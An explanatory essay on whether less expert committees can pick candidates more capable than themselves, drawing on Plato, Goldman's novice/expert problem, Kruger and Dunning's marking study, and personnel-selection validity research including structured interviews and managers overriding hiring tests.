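# How well less expert committees pick candidates more capable than themselves

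## What is hard about judging someone who knows more than you?

Hospital administrators appoint surgeons. Research councils fund physicists on the advice of panels in which nobody works on the applicant's problem, and juries decide which of two engineers to believe about why a bridge fell. In all these cases the chooser (the person or committee that makes the selection) knows less about the work than the candidates do. This difference is the expertise gap, which may be slight, as when a good chemist hires a better one, or close to total, as when a parent picks a neurosurgeon. It now also exists between people and the AI systems they choose for work they could not do themselves. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether such a choice can be more than luck, and psychologists who study hiring have measured how much better than luck it is.

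### Plato's doctor

The difficulty is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927). In a conversation with Socrates, Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", meaning knowledge of what counts as knowledge and what doesn't, with no subject matter of its own. Its appeal is political, because rulers who had this science could find out who knows what and give every task to the right person, and the state would run "without error".

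Socrates grants for the sake of argument that the science exists, then asks what someone who had it could do with it. Suppose he wants to find out whether a man is a doctor or a fraud. Medicine deals with health and disease, so he has to test whether the man speaks truly about sick people and treats them rightly. Nobody can judge either without knowing medicine, so the examiner would have to be a doctor himself. In general, a craftsman can recognise only his "fellow-artist". Socrates concedes to Critias that someone with a general grasp of what knowledge is may "probe more surely" the claims of other people, but only about things he has also learnt himself.

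In a Gresham College lecture on experts and politics, Lane (2024) relates the same question to a present-day case, the climate scientists who advise governments through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and few ministers could check the climate models behind that advice.

The *Charmides* gives a very strong argument about checking a doctor's reasoning, but the argument has gaps. It sits awkwardly with other dialogues, where Socrates cross-examines people about virtue while professing to know nothing about it, though he would presumably reply that catching someone in a contradiction takes no special knowledge. Plato also sorts everybody into those who have the relevant skill and those who lack it, whereas most hiring committees have some of it. The *Charmides* leaves open how well a fairly good chemist can judge an excellent one.

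### Judging the arguments or judging the arguers

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), gave Plato's question its modern form, which he calls the novice/2-expert problem. The problem is whether a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other can have good grounds for believing one over the other. He has no opinions of his own in the field, or none he trusts enough to use, and he can't become an expert before he has to decide. Scientists judging each other mostly avoid this problem because they can compare a colleague's claims with their own beliefs, a method known as calibration. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, explains that calibration fails for lay people because they hold few beliefs about a specialised field, and those may be mostly false, so the candidate who agrees with them could easily be the worse one.

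Grundmann also separates two easily confused questions: whether someone is a real expert at all, and which of several real experts is better. Plato's worry about quacks concerns the first question. A board with five qualified surgeons on its shortlist has mostly answered that one and is trying to detect much smaller differences between the candidates.

Goldman suggests that novices judge the people arguing rather than their arguments. A novice can seldom see for himself that an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion, because many of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that only people inside the field can check them. But suppose one expert rebuts every piece of evidence that her rival brings, while the rival never manages to rebut any of hers. The novice can notice this pattern even though he can't tell whether any single rebuttal is correct, and the most likely explanation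 may be that she knows more. Goldman admits that this inference is delicate, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Besides argument, he lists four other sources of evidence: agreement among experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks novices cannot get around their lack of expertise, because they need much of the missing knowledge to tell mastery from polish, or healthy agreement from herding. Levy's cases are long public disputes, such as the one over climate change, where one side may be working hard to imitate expertise. An appointments committee usually has an easier task. In a footnote that matters a good deal for committees, Levy also concedes that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, since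 the chooser can build on whatever the rivals agree about.

Time helps as well. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. At present it takes an astronomer to say whether that is true; on the day, anyone in the street can look up. Patients recover or they don't, and a layman can see which. (Levy has a good warning here. Brakes that work are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, and no evidence that the car needed new ones.)

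Goldman and Levy argue about when a novice is justified in trusting someone. A committee that makes fifty appointments needs to choose better than a lottery would, but it does not need justified certainty about any one appointment. We can measure whether it chooses better than a lottery.

### Three ways to choose badly

When the weaker candidate gets the job, an outsider can't tell why. The chooser may have been unable to see who was better, which is Plato's worry. He may have judged the candidates accurately but valued the wrong quality, as when a board that needs safe operations appoints the surgeon with the most publications. Or he may have known who was better and not wanted her, because she might make him look bad or take his job.

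These call for different remedies. Better information about the candidates helps a chooser who can't tell them apart. It doesn't help the board that prizes publications, which will only identify the most published surgeon more reliably. It may do harm when the chooser is a jealous head of department, because it shows him exactly whom to avoid.

### Validity and its relatives

Psychologists check a selection by comparing it with a criterion, a later outcome such as job performance or citations that stands for what the chooser wanted. The validity of a judgement is its correlation with the criterion, where 0 means the judgement is useless and 1 means it is perfect. A proxy is any observable sign, such as a degree or a test score, that the chooser uses in place of the ability itself, and it has a validity too. If the hospital board ranks surgeons perfectly by publications, and publications correlate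 0.2 with safe operations, the validity of its ranking is 0.2.

Findings about how well committees choose depend on how studies measure the candidates' later performance, and these measures are often poor. Many studies of hiring use supervisors' ratings. When the supervisor knows less than the employee, the expertise gap affects those ratings too.

Reliability is the extent to which different judges agree about the same candidate, or one judge rates the candidate the same way on different days. Ranking applicants by height would be very reliable but useless for choosing the most capable. But low reliability limits validity. In the standard theory of testing, validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability, so if two interviewers' ratings correlate only 0.25, neither interviewer alone can be expected to reach a validity above 0.5, however wise they are.

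A judgement's value added is what it predicts beyond what the candidate's record already predicts. A day of interviews with a validity of 0.4 has contributed nothing if the exam results already in the file would have given the same ranking. Burgoyne et al. (2025) examined whether tests of attention control, working memory and reasoning improve on the scores that the US military already uses for its trainees. Among student air traffic controllers, attention control on its own accounted for 9.1% of the variation in academic performance, against 5.2% for the Armed Forces Qualification Test. Among student naval aviators, the new tests added little, and the addition was not statistically significant. The value a measure adds can therefore depend on the job.

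### The candidates nobody hears from again

A hospital that hires one of five surgeons finds out how that surgeon performs, but never how the other four would have performed. Most evidence about selection lacks the same information about rejected candidates. This distorts the evidence that remains, because the people selected vary less than the applicants did in the quality the committee selected for.

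Narrowing the spread of scores lowers their correlation with everything else, an effect called range restriction. The psychometrician Harold Gulliksen illustrates it with a scatter plot of test scores against a criterion, in which the correlation within a narrow band of scores is much lower than in the whole group. If a committee's ratings correlate 0.42 with performance among all applicants and the committee hires the top-rated fifth, the correlation among those hired will be only about 0.21. Anyone who studied only the people hired would conclude that the committee was half as good at judging applicants as it is.

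Selection can also make a useful proxy look worthless. An applicant hired despite a weak degree presumably had other strengths, so degrees may predict very little among employees even if they predicted a lot among applicants.

Real cases without the distortion are rare. *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range* (1993) describes one, a psychology department that admitted doctoral students without regard to their scores on the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate school. The 138 students who enrolled had almost the same spread of scores as the 204 applicants. Validities ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, considerably higher than usually reported. Those figures shouldn't be expected in every department, but the theory does predict higher validities when the distortion is absent.

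Raw validities tend to be too low, and statisticians have had formulas to correct them since 1903. But the formulas require data on how the applicants differed from the people hired, which employers often fail to record. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (National Research Council, 1991) also notes that selection seldom works by a cutoff on one score, since it depends on several measures, administrative decisions and the candidates' own choices. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that earlier reviews had often corrected far too much, and lowered the estimates for many common hiring methods by 0.10 to 0.20.

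### What a given validity buys

Schmidt and Hunter (1998) explain in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* that the practical value of a selection method is directly proportional to its validity. To see why, suppose that the candidates' abilities and the committee's ratings both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and measure both in standard deviations from the average. About two thirds of a normal pool lie within one standard deviation of the average. A candidate's expected ability is then her rating multiplied by the validity, because the rest of the rating is noise, which averages out to zero.

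Now the committee takes the top-rated of n candidates. How high that top rating will be depends only on n: on average it equals the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. So

**expected gain = validity × expected maximum of n standard normal draws**

where the gain is how far the chosen candidate's ability lies, on average, above the mean of the pool. The maximum has no tidy general formula. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, lists computed values, among them 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.75 for two hundred.

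With only two candidates, the committee picks the better one with probability 1/2 + arcsin(validity)/π, with the arcsine in radians. This follows because the difference between the candidates' ratings and the difference between their abilities are also normally distributed, the correlation between these differences is again the validity, and the committee is right whenever they have the same sign.

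The table shows how this works out for validities of 0.19 and 0.42, roughly what researchers have found for unstructured and structured job interviews. It also includes a lottery and a perfect judge for comparison.

| Validity | Gain, best-rated of 10 | Gain, best-rated of 200 | Chance of picking the better of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 56% |
| 0.42 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 64% |
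| 1 | 1.54 | 2.75 | 100% |

A gain of 0.65 means that the typical choice ranks above about 74% of the pool. A perfect judge would do much better, but the gain is still worth having. Interviewing more candidates does little to make up for poor judgment. The committee with a validity of 0.19 does worse with two hundred candidates than the other committee does with ten.

The figures for two candidates look poor compared with the gains, and 56% is only slightly better than a coin flip. But most mistakes happen when the two candidates are close in ability, so many of them do little harm. This depends on ability following a bell curve. In a field where a few people are far ahead of everyone else, missing one of them does much more harm.

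The formula does not include the chooser's own ability, so what a chooser knows matters only through its effect on validity. A committee of Nobel laureates and a committee of middling physicists will gain the same 0.65 from ten candidates if both rate with a validity of 0.42. A coach with a stopwatch can pick the fastest of ten runners and hardly ever be wrong, even if all of them are faster than he ever was. In the *Charmides*, Plato in effect held that validity is zero for anyone who lacks the skill being judged, an extreme position that an experiment could refute.

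The empirical question is how fast the validity of a chooser's ratings falls as the expertise gap grows. It might hardly fall, as when a slow runner times a fast one with a stopwatch, or it might collapse at the chooser's own level, so that she can rank only the candidates below her. This is hard to measure because strong pools are often narrow. Earlier rounds have already removed the weak candidates, which lowers validity in the final round even if the chooser judges as well as ever. Researchers who find that committees do badly among the best candidates therefore have to rule out this range restriction before blaming the committee.

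## Can people recognise ability greater than their own?

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) contains one of the few direct measurements of how a judge's own ability affects her judgement. The paper became famous for a different finding, that people who do badly on a test tend to think they did well, which is now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. In the second phase of their third study, Kruger and Dunning asked some of the students from the first phase to judge other people's work.

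### Marking other students' papers

The study began with 84 Cornell undergraduates taking a 20-question grammar test. In each question, part of a sentence was underlined, and the student either accepted it as correct or picked one of four rewordings. Four to six weeks later, all 17 students in the lowest-scoring quarter and all 19 in the highest returned at the researchers' invitation. Each received five classmates' tests and estimated how many questions each classmate had got right. The scores on the five tests had the same average and spread as those of the whole class, so the results were not distorted by a narrow range of scores.

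Kruger and Dunning correlated each marker's marks with the true scores, which in effect measures the marker's validity. The correlation averaged 0.37 among low-scoring markers and 0.66 among high-scoring ones. Across the five papers, the low scorers' marks were wrong by a total of 17.4 questions and the high scorers' by 9.2.

The weak markers were clearly worse, but their average correlation of 0.37 was well above zero. Random marking would produce an average that high across 17 such correlations only about once in a thousand experiments. On the bell-curve assumptions of the previous section, a marker with a validity of 0.37 picks the better of two candidates 62% of the time, against 73% for a marker with a validity of 0.66. Choosing the top-marked of five papers gains 0.43 standard deviations with the weak markers and 0.77 with the strong ones, so the weak markers would provide a little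 over half the benefit.

They also had the harder job. On average the low scorers stood at about the 10th percentile of the class, so nearly every paper in front of them was by somebody better at grammar than they were. The high scorers were mostly marking people worse than themselves. In the *Charmides*, Plato implied that someone who lacks a skill can't judge it at all, and these students could. (They didn't lack it entirely. Guessing would have earned them about 4 questions out of 20, and they averaged 9.2.)

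The weak markers were very poor at estimating how good each classmate was, though. The class averaged about 13 out of 20, and the gap between its top and bottom quarters suggests that a typical paper was a little over two questions from that average. Someone who wrote "13" on all five papers without reading them would have been wrong by roughly 11 questions in total. The weak markers' total error was much larger than that, and the high scorers' was only slightly smaller. The weak markers' rankings were still of some use, and a committee usually needs to know the order of the candidates more than their exact level.

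After marking, the students looked at their own tests again and re-rated themselves. The high scorers raised their estimates from the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to their actual standing at the 89th. Kruger and Dunning argue that the high scorers had assumed everyone else found the test easy too, and that marking the papers corrected this assumption. The low scorers raised their estimates from about the 61st percentile to the 65th, which was in the wrong direction but not a statistically significant change.

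A study of medical students by Hodges, Regehr and Martin (2001), described in Dunning's *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2011), gave a similar result. Students watched videotapes of other students interviewing patients. The best interviewers then raised their ratings of themselves towards their supervisors' ratings, while the worst did not change theirs. This is weaker evidence about choosing than the grammar marks, because it concerns what people conclude about themselves. A head of department who wrongly believes she is as good as any of five applicants might still rank them correctly and hire the right one.

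### The quarrel over self-assessment

Critics have challenged the Dunning–Kruger effect on statistical grounds for more than twenty years. Krueger and Mueller (2002) argued that it combines regression to the mean with most people's habit of rating themselves above average. Regression to the mean occurs when two measures are imperfectly correlated, so that people who are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other. Together, these would make the worst performers overestimate themselves most even if they were no worse than others at judging their own ability.

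An article in Fortune (2023) describes how its author and colleagues gave 1,154 fictional people random test scores and random self-ratings, and still found that the lowest scorers overestimated themselves. Random self-ratings must produce this result, because every group then rates itself at about the 50th percentile on average. The bottom quarter's true average is near the 12th percentile, so it overestimates itself by almost 40 points.

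Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found that people rate themselves higher when a task feels easy and lower when it feels hard. On hard tasks, low scorers rated themselves fairly accurately, while high scorers were badly wrong.

Dunning has answers to most of these objections. Correcting for unreliability in the test barely reduces the overestimation. Burson and colleagues relied mainly on trivia questions, where people often know that they don't know the answer, and their objection concerns comparisons with other people, whereas low scorers also overestimate how many questions they got right. In one experiment, students offered $100 for guessing their own score exactly were no more accurate than students offered nothing. Dunning also argues that calling the effect regression only relabels it, because that doesn't explain why self-ratings are so weakly related to ability. This last argument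 seems only half right. If everyone is equally bad at rating themselves, incompetent people are unaware of their incompetence, but they are no worse than anyone else at judging their own ability.

Most of the dispute over self-assessment doesn't affect a committee choosing somebody else. In the self-assessment graphs, a student's test score both decides which group he belongs to and serves as the truth against which his self-rating is judged, so an unlucky score creates an apparent overestimate. In the marking experiment, the true scores belonged to other students. Luck could still put a marker in the wrong group, but that would make the two groups look more alike, so the real difference may be larger than the one reported. Random marking would have given both groups a correlation near zero. The objection about easy and hard tasks applies to the total error, which is large for a marker who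 is harsh with everyone, but not to the correlations, which don't change if a marker scores every paper three questions too low.

Dunning told Powell in an interview (*David Dunning*, 2024) that his critics tend to concentrate on the first two of the four 1999 studies. He has a point when it comes to judging other people.

The marking experiment has other weaknesses. It involved 36 people and one subject, and the difference between 0.37 and 0.66 only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. The middle half of the class did not return, so the experiment compares only the lowest and highest scorers. Low scorers may also have been careless and rushed both the test and the marking, in which case ignorance of grammar would only partly explain their poor marking.

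In Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning answered an objection from researchers who had statistically separated the ability to judge a performance from the ability to produce one. After this separation, high performers were no better than low performers at judging how they had done. Dunning replied that high performers were better before the separation, because their expertise helped them both perform and judge, and that the two abilities can't be separated in real life. He is surely right about people choosing candidates, since a hiring committee judges with whatever knowledge it has. But the finding is good news if it also holds for judging others, because it would mean that weak judges lack knowledge of the field, which other people can supply, rather than good judgement in general.

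### Do people miss excellence more than incompetence?

In *On Identifying Human Capital*, Dunning (2015) extended the argument from poor performers to everyone. Dunning argues that most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they fail to recognise genius and superior ideas, and organisations have trouble noticing their most expert members. He calls this the problem of the "flawed evaluator". The chapter is a selective review that builds mostly on work about the Dunning–Kruger effect.

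Few numbers support the claim. In SmartPlanet's *Q&A* interview, Dunning described experiments in which people took a test of logical reasoning and then estimated other students' scores on it. They were accurate about a student who got 4 questions out of 20 right, but thought a student with a perfect 20 had got 12 or 13. Offering up to $50 for correct estimates made no difference. Dunning gave no sample size or correlations. He also said that people agree about who the worst performers are but disagree about the best. That disagreement would matter more to a committee than the underestimate does, but he gave no figure for it.

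Dunning's explanation is that when someone else's answer differs from yours, you take it to be wrong. It's worth working out what follows from that. Suppose a marker gets a fraction *p* of the questions right and uses her own answers as the key. A candidate gets a fraction *q* right, and each question has *k* wrong options, all equally tempting. If the two people's mistakes are unrelated, the share of the candidate's answers that she marks as correct is, on average,

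**pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/k**

The first term covers questions that both got right, and the second covers those where both chose the same wrong answer. The middle column of the table applies the formula to a marker who gets 13 out of 20, with four wrong options per question. The right-hand column drops the assumption that mistakes are unrelated. It assumes instead that the questions run from easy to hard, and that each person gets every question right up to their own limit and the rest wrong.

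| Candidate's true score | Average mark, unrelated mistakes | Average mark, questions ordered by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| 13 | 9.1 | 14.8 |
| 16 | 10.8 | 14.0 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

The middle column reproduces Dunning's figures, where the marker scores the poor student correctly but gives the perfect one 13. She still ranks everyone in the correct order, including people far above her, so she would hire the right person despite badly underrating the best candidates. In the right-hand column, she ranks candidates correctly up to her own level and in reverse order above it. The best candidates differ from her only on the hard questions, where she is wrong, so she marks them down for each extra answer they know.

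People who see a perfect score as a 12 or 13 may still be able to pick the best candidate. That depends on whether better candidates also do better on the parts of the job that the chooser understands. Kruger and Dunning's low scorers were mostly marking tests by people who had scored higher than they had, and the positive correlation among them suggests that grammar is not much like the right-hand column, though a specialised field might be. The model also assumes that markers never change their minds when they see a better answer than their own, but real markers sometimes do.

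The other half of the claim, that everybody can spot poor work, is too generous. Dunning himself describes a study in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched the video with an instructor. The students noticed about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors noticed more than six. The students caught 92% of the errors involving gloves but only 15% of those involving swabs. They were judging their own work, but a patient choosing between nurses by watching them would presumably have similar gaps. In another study, psychology graduate students looked for flaws in the methods of four studies and then rated how well they had done. Their ratings did not reflect how many flaws they had missed, so a reviewer who overlooks half the problems in a proposal may feel as confident as one who finds them all.

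### When a better answer can be shown to be better

Dunning argues that in many fields, judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing one. He and Kruger applied this to grammar and logic, but not to basketball, where a coach who can't dunk may understand the game superbly, or to calligraphy, where an appraiser without a steady hand may still judge the work well. Dunning told Nautilus that in golf, he can tell how badly he plays when his ball goes into the trees.

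People can sometimes recognise ability greater than their own in purely mental tasks too. Dunning reports an experiment with Boggle, a game in which players search a grid of letters for words. After three puzzles, participants thought they had missed 18 words on average, but they had missed 154. Even so, a player needs only a rival's word list and a dictionary to see that the rival is better. Checking that an answer is right without being able to produce it is called verification. Where this is possible, a chooser can be much less capable than the candidate and still choose well.

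Some problems fall between golf and grammar because their answers are hard to find but easy to accept after an explanation. Kruger and Dunning's fourth study used ten of these. A typical one shows four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, and asks which cards you must turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, because the A might have an even number on the back and the 4 might have a vowel. Nothing on the back of the other two could break the rule. Most people have trouble thinking of the 4 but readily accept it once they hear the reason.

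The students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 of the ten problems on average but believed they had solved 5.5. The researchers gave a random half of all participants a training packet that took about ten minutes. In the bottom quarter, students who received the packet correctly judged whether they were right on 9.3 of their ten answers, compared with 3.5 for those who didn't. Because the training was assigned at random, carelessness can't explain the difference. The students judged only their own answers, so extending the result to judging other people is an inference, but it seems a safe one for problems this small.

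Psychologists who study groups call an answer demonstrable when a member who has it can show the others that it is right. The others need enough shared background to follow the argument, and the expert needs the time and patience to make it. Ten minutes was enough for the card problems. A hospital board may need several years to understand a surgeon's explanation of why her technique is better, and no explanation can establish that a sales forecast is right before the sales come in.

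### Finding the expert and then listening to her

Work groups face this problem whenever some members know more than others. Bunderson and Barton, in *Status cues and expertise assessment in groups*, review evidence that groups perform better when they correctly identify their more expert members and defer to them. They add that this is difficult because people can't see expertise directly and have to infer it from visible cues. For both points, they cite experiments by Littlepage and colleagues in the 1990s. Groups often defer to a member who only seems expert, or overlook an expert who doesn't seem like one.

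Bunderson studied this outside the laboratory, in self-managing production teams at a large American technology company. According to WashU's *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues*, team members inferred each other's expertise partly from experience and education and partly from characteristics such as race and gender. Teams that had been together longer, or that made decisions more democratically, relied more on experience and education, and teams that relied more on these cues performed better. The direction of cause is uncertain, because a team that is already doing well may find it easier to be democratic and fair-minded. The study also compared cues and did not measure how often a team correctly named its best member.

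Telling people the results is a more direct remedy. The Boggle players lowered their opinion of their own ability once they saw the full list of words they had missed, and in a follow-up experiment they bet less money on beating another student. The weak grammarians had learnt nothing about their own ability from seeing their classmates' better answers, probably because they had to work out which answers were right using the same knowledge of grammar that had led to their low scores, whereas the Boggle players were shown the right answers.

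Coll, Bain and colleagues (2024), in *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?*, confirmed that feedback helps people to recognise expertise in others too. In their main experiment, putting the worst performer in charge of a group's decisions did harm only when the group had first received feedback on performance. In two further studies, people who knew that power and ability were mismatched thought the arrangement less fair and expected less success. Coll and colleagues suggest that this knowledge itself damages decisions. A group that learns who its expert is may therefore end up worse off if somebody else keeps the final say.

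In Bunderson's teams, too, members gained influence either because colleagues recognised their expertise or because they held a formal leadership role, and the same person need not have both. A manager can know that a new engineer is better than he is and still overrule her, out of pride or because he will be blamed if she is wrong.

The manager will sometimes be right to overrule the engineer. Dunning told Nautilus that in his recent work, experts are right more often than novices and better at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones. But he said that when experts are wrong, they are even more confident than novices. The engineer's certainty is therefore a poor guide to when the manager should overrule her.

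## How well do employers predict who will perform?

Psychologists have checked employers' choices against later job performance for about a century, so hiring offers far more evidence than a few dozen students marking grammar tests. But nearly all of it compares methods of choosing, such as interviews and tests, rather than the people who use them, so it bears only indirectly on how much the chooser's own ability matters.

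Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary was the standard reference on these methods until Sackett and colleagues revised it in 2022. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new estimates side by side. The table gives the average validity of seven methods for predicting overall job performance. In about one setting in ten, the validity is lower than the figure in the last column.

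| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Lowest tenth of settings fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

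A job knowledge test measures what a candidate knows about the job, and a cognitive ability test measures general reasoning. In a work sample, the candidate does part of the job. Biographical data come from a questionnaire about the candidate's past, and the employer weights each answer by how well it predicted earlier employees' performance.

Structured interviews predict performance best on average, at 0.42, but the middle 80% of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer biographical data, which do slightly worse on average but have a better worst case. Unstructured interviews, where the interviewer asks whatever seems useful at the time, don't predict performance in the worst tenth of settings. A combination of six methods, including structured interviews, biographical data and cognitive tests, reaches about 0.61.

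Years of experience predict performance very poorly. A committee that always picks the more experienced of two candidates will choose the better one about 52% of the time. Most people in these studies presumably already had enough experience to get the job, so the figure measures how much further years add. It doesn't imply that a surgeon in her first week is as good as one with ten years' experience.

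The validity estimate for work samples, which Schmidt and Hunter had ranked first, fell more than any other in the table. Work samples are still among the better methods, but like job knowledge tests, they only suit candidates who already know the work, so a firm that trains its recruits from scratch can't use either.

### Why the estimates fell

Psychologists who study work had treated cognitive ability as the best predictor of job performance for half a century, according to SIOP, their professional society. In the revised ranking it came fifth, mostly because reviewers changed how they corrected the raw correlations.

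Suppose a firm gives its current employees a reasoning test, and their scores correlate 0.24 with their supervisors' ratings. This probably understates how well the test predicts performance. Supervisors disagree with each other, which makes their ratings noisy, and employees' scores usually vary less than applicants' scores do (range restriction). To correct for the noise, reviewers divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, the value Sackett and colleagues used, the correlation rises from 0.24 to 0.31.

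The dispute concerns the second correction, for range restriction. It needs a number *U*, the standard deviation of the applicants' test scores divided by that of the employees' scores. If the firm hired on test scores alone, and *r* is the correlation after the first correction, then

**corrected validity = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))**

If *U* is 1.5, the 0.31 rises to 0.44. Hunter used a similar value of *U* in 1983 for the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test whose data long supplied the standard estimate of how well cognitive ability predicts job performance.

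Few studies report *U*, so reviewers averaged the values they could find and applied the average to every study. Those values came mostly from predictive studies, in which researchers test applicants and later measure how well those hired perform. But about 80% of the studies are concurrent, in which researchers test people who already have the job. Firms almost never used the test under study to hire those people, so their scores should be spread nearly as widely as applicants' scores.

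We can calculate the size of the error from the bell-curve assumptions. Suppose the firm hired the top tenth of applicants on some other measure, which correlates 0.5 with the reasoning test. This removes about 83% of that measure's variance. The variance of the reasoning test scores falls by only 0.5² times as much, or about 21%, so their standard deviation falls by 11%. *U* is then about 1.12, and the formula raises 0.31 only to 0.34. Sackett and colleagues consider 0.5 a high correlation between two different selection methods, so they expect most concurrent studies to need even less correction. Where they had no good information about *U*, they made no correction, because they preferred a small underestimate to a large overestimate.

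In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) object that this treats every such study as if *U* were exactly 1. They report that the spread of employees' scores is typically about 0.7 times that of applicants' scores on cognitive tests and about 0.9 times on personality tests, and they think even 0.9 can call for a substantial correction. When a study has no data on applicants, they would estimate the applicants' spread from national norms and reduce it a little, because people who apply for the same job resemble each other.

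*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 2023) points out that selection continues after hiring. Firms dismiss weak employees and promote strong ones, and some of the best candidates turn down the offer. This narrows the range of people left for researchers to test, and the classical formulas don't account for it.

Oh and colleagues also cited a 1984 review by Schmitt and others, which had found similar raw validities in predictive and concurrent studies. Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* that the quotation left out the second half of the review's sentence. For cognitive tests, the average raw validity was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the scores, and 0.26 in those where the employer used them to hire. Range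 restriction would produce this pattern. They also repeated Hunter's calculation on newer data from the same government test, which covered about 38,000 people, as many as the older data. They estimated that the spread of scores was only 6% wider among applicants than among employees, whereas Hunter had found 50%.

This reply shows that the old correction was much too large for most of the studies. It is less convincing as a reason to make no correction, and the older data on cognitive ability may well support a figure somewhat above 0.31.

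Newer data suggest that cognitive tests have a lower validity. Sackett and colleagues describe a 2022 analysis by Griebe and others of 113 studies from this century, in which the tests' average validity was 0.16 before correction and 0.23 after. Griebe and colleagues suspect that validity is lower because work has changed. The older studies came largely from manufacturing, where performance meant the amount and quality of output, whereas employers now also value teamwork. Critics suspected that the newer studies favoured other selection methods over cognitive tests, but Sackett and colleagues found no sign of this in a preliminary check.

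### What structure does for the interviewer

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, which are based on an analysis of the job, and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. A hospital hiring a ward manager might ask each candidate to describe a time when two nurses disagreed about a patient's care. The scale has anchors, which are written examples of answers that earn each score. A 1 might go to a candidate who backed the more senior nurse without asking questions, and a 3 to one who heard both nurses and settled the matter. A candidate who also changed the handover routine to keep the problem from coming back might get a 5.

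The interviewer scores each answer separately so that a charming reply to the first question doesn't affect the score for the fifth. If there is a panel, its members write down their scores before they talk to each other.

Much of the expertise in such an interview comes from whoever wrote the questions and anchors, who has to know what good ward managers do. The interviewer only has to decide which description an answer most resembles, which is much easier. It is a little like giving Kruger and Dunning's weak markers an answer key. An organisation that has one person who understands the job, or access to one for an afternoon, can use that person's knowledge in every interview.

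Borrowed expertise is probably only part of the reason structured interviews beat unstructured ones by 0.23. Asking every candidate the same questions also makes interviewers more consistent, which would help even those who know the work well.

The anchors work less well when candidates are better than the person who wrote them. Nobody can score above the top anchor, so a very good answer and a brilliant one both get a 5. A brilliant answer that the writer didn't foresee may score below 5, because it resembles none of the descriptions.

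If structure helped mainly by lending interviewers other people's expertise, it should help an ignorant interviewer a lot and a knowledgeable one only a little. Sackett and colleagues' table can't show whether it does, because it groups studies by method rather than by who did the interviewing. The closest evidence they mention is a 1987 review by Gaugler and others of assessment centres, where trained observers watch candidates do simulated work, usually for managerial jobs. Teams that included both psychologists and managers predicted performance better than teams with only one or the other. Perhaps knowing the job and knowing how to assess people both help.

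But that comparison is between professions, so it doesn't show whether a better manager is a better judge of managers. The table also contains nothing like Kruger and Dunning's comparison of weak and strong markers. There is therefore very little direct evidence here that more capable interviewers choose better, or that they don't.

### Managers who overruled a test

Experienced recruiters often feel they can see something in a candidate that a test has missed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied what happened when they acted on that feeling. It used data from 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. Each firm introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. The test's supplier had based the ratings on how earlier employees' answers related to their later success. Recruiters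 saw the ratings but could ignore them.

The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare hires with and without it. They judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. This measure is crude in most jobs but reasonable here, since the median worker left after 99 days and the firms paid for training in the first few weeks. Workers hired with the help of the test stayed about 25% longer.

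They then counted the exceptions made by 445 hiring managers, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired. Some pools offer more opportunities for this than others, so they divided each count by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. If managers made exceptions because they had noticed real strengths, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

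Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires. A manager one standard deviation above average in exceptions hired people who stayed for 6 to 7% less time. A firm whose managers were at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers were at the 90th.

Hoffman and colleagues also compared workers hired as exceptions with applicants the manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, but only about 4% longer than the yellows, and the 4% estimate is imprecise.

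The managers might have accepted workers who would leave sooner in order to get faster ones. But Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and managers who made more exceptions did no better on that either. Yellow applicants might also have got jobs only because green ones had turned them down. The data don't include job offers, so they can't rule this out directly, but the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should have happened less often.

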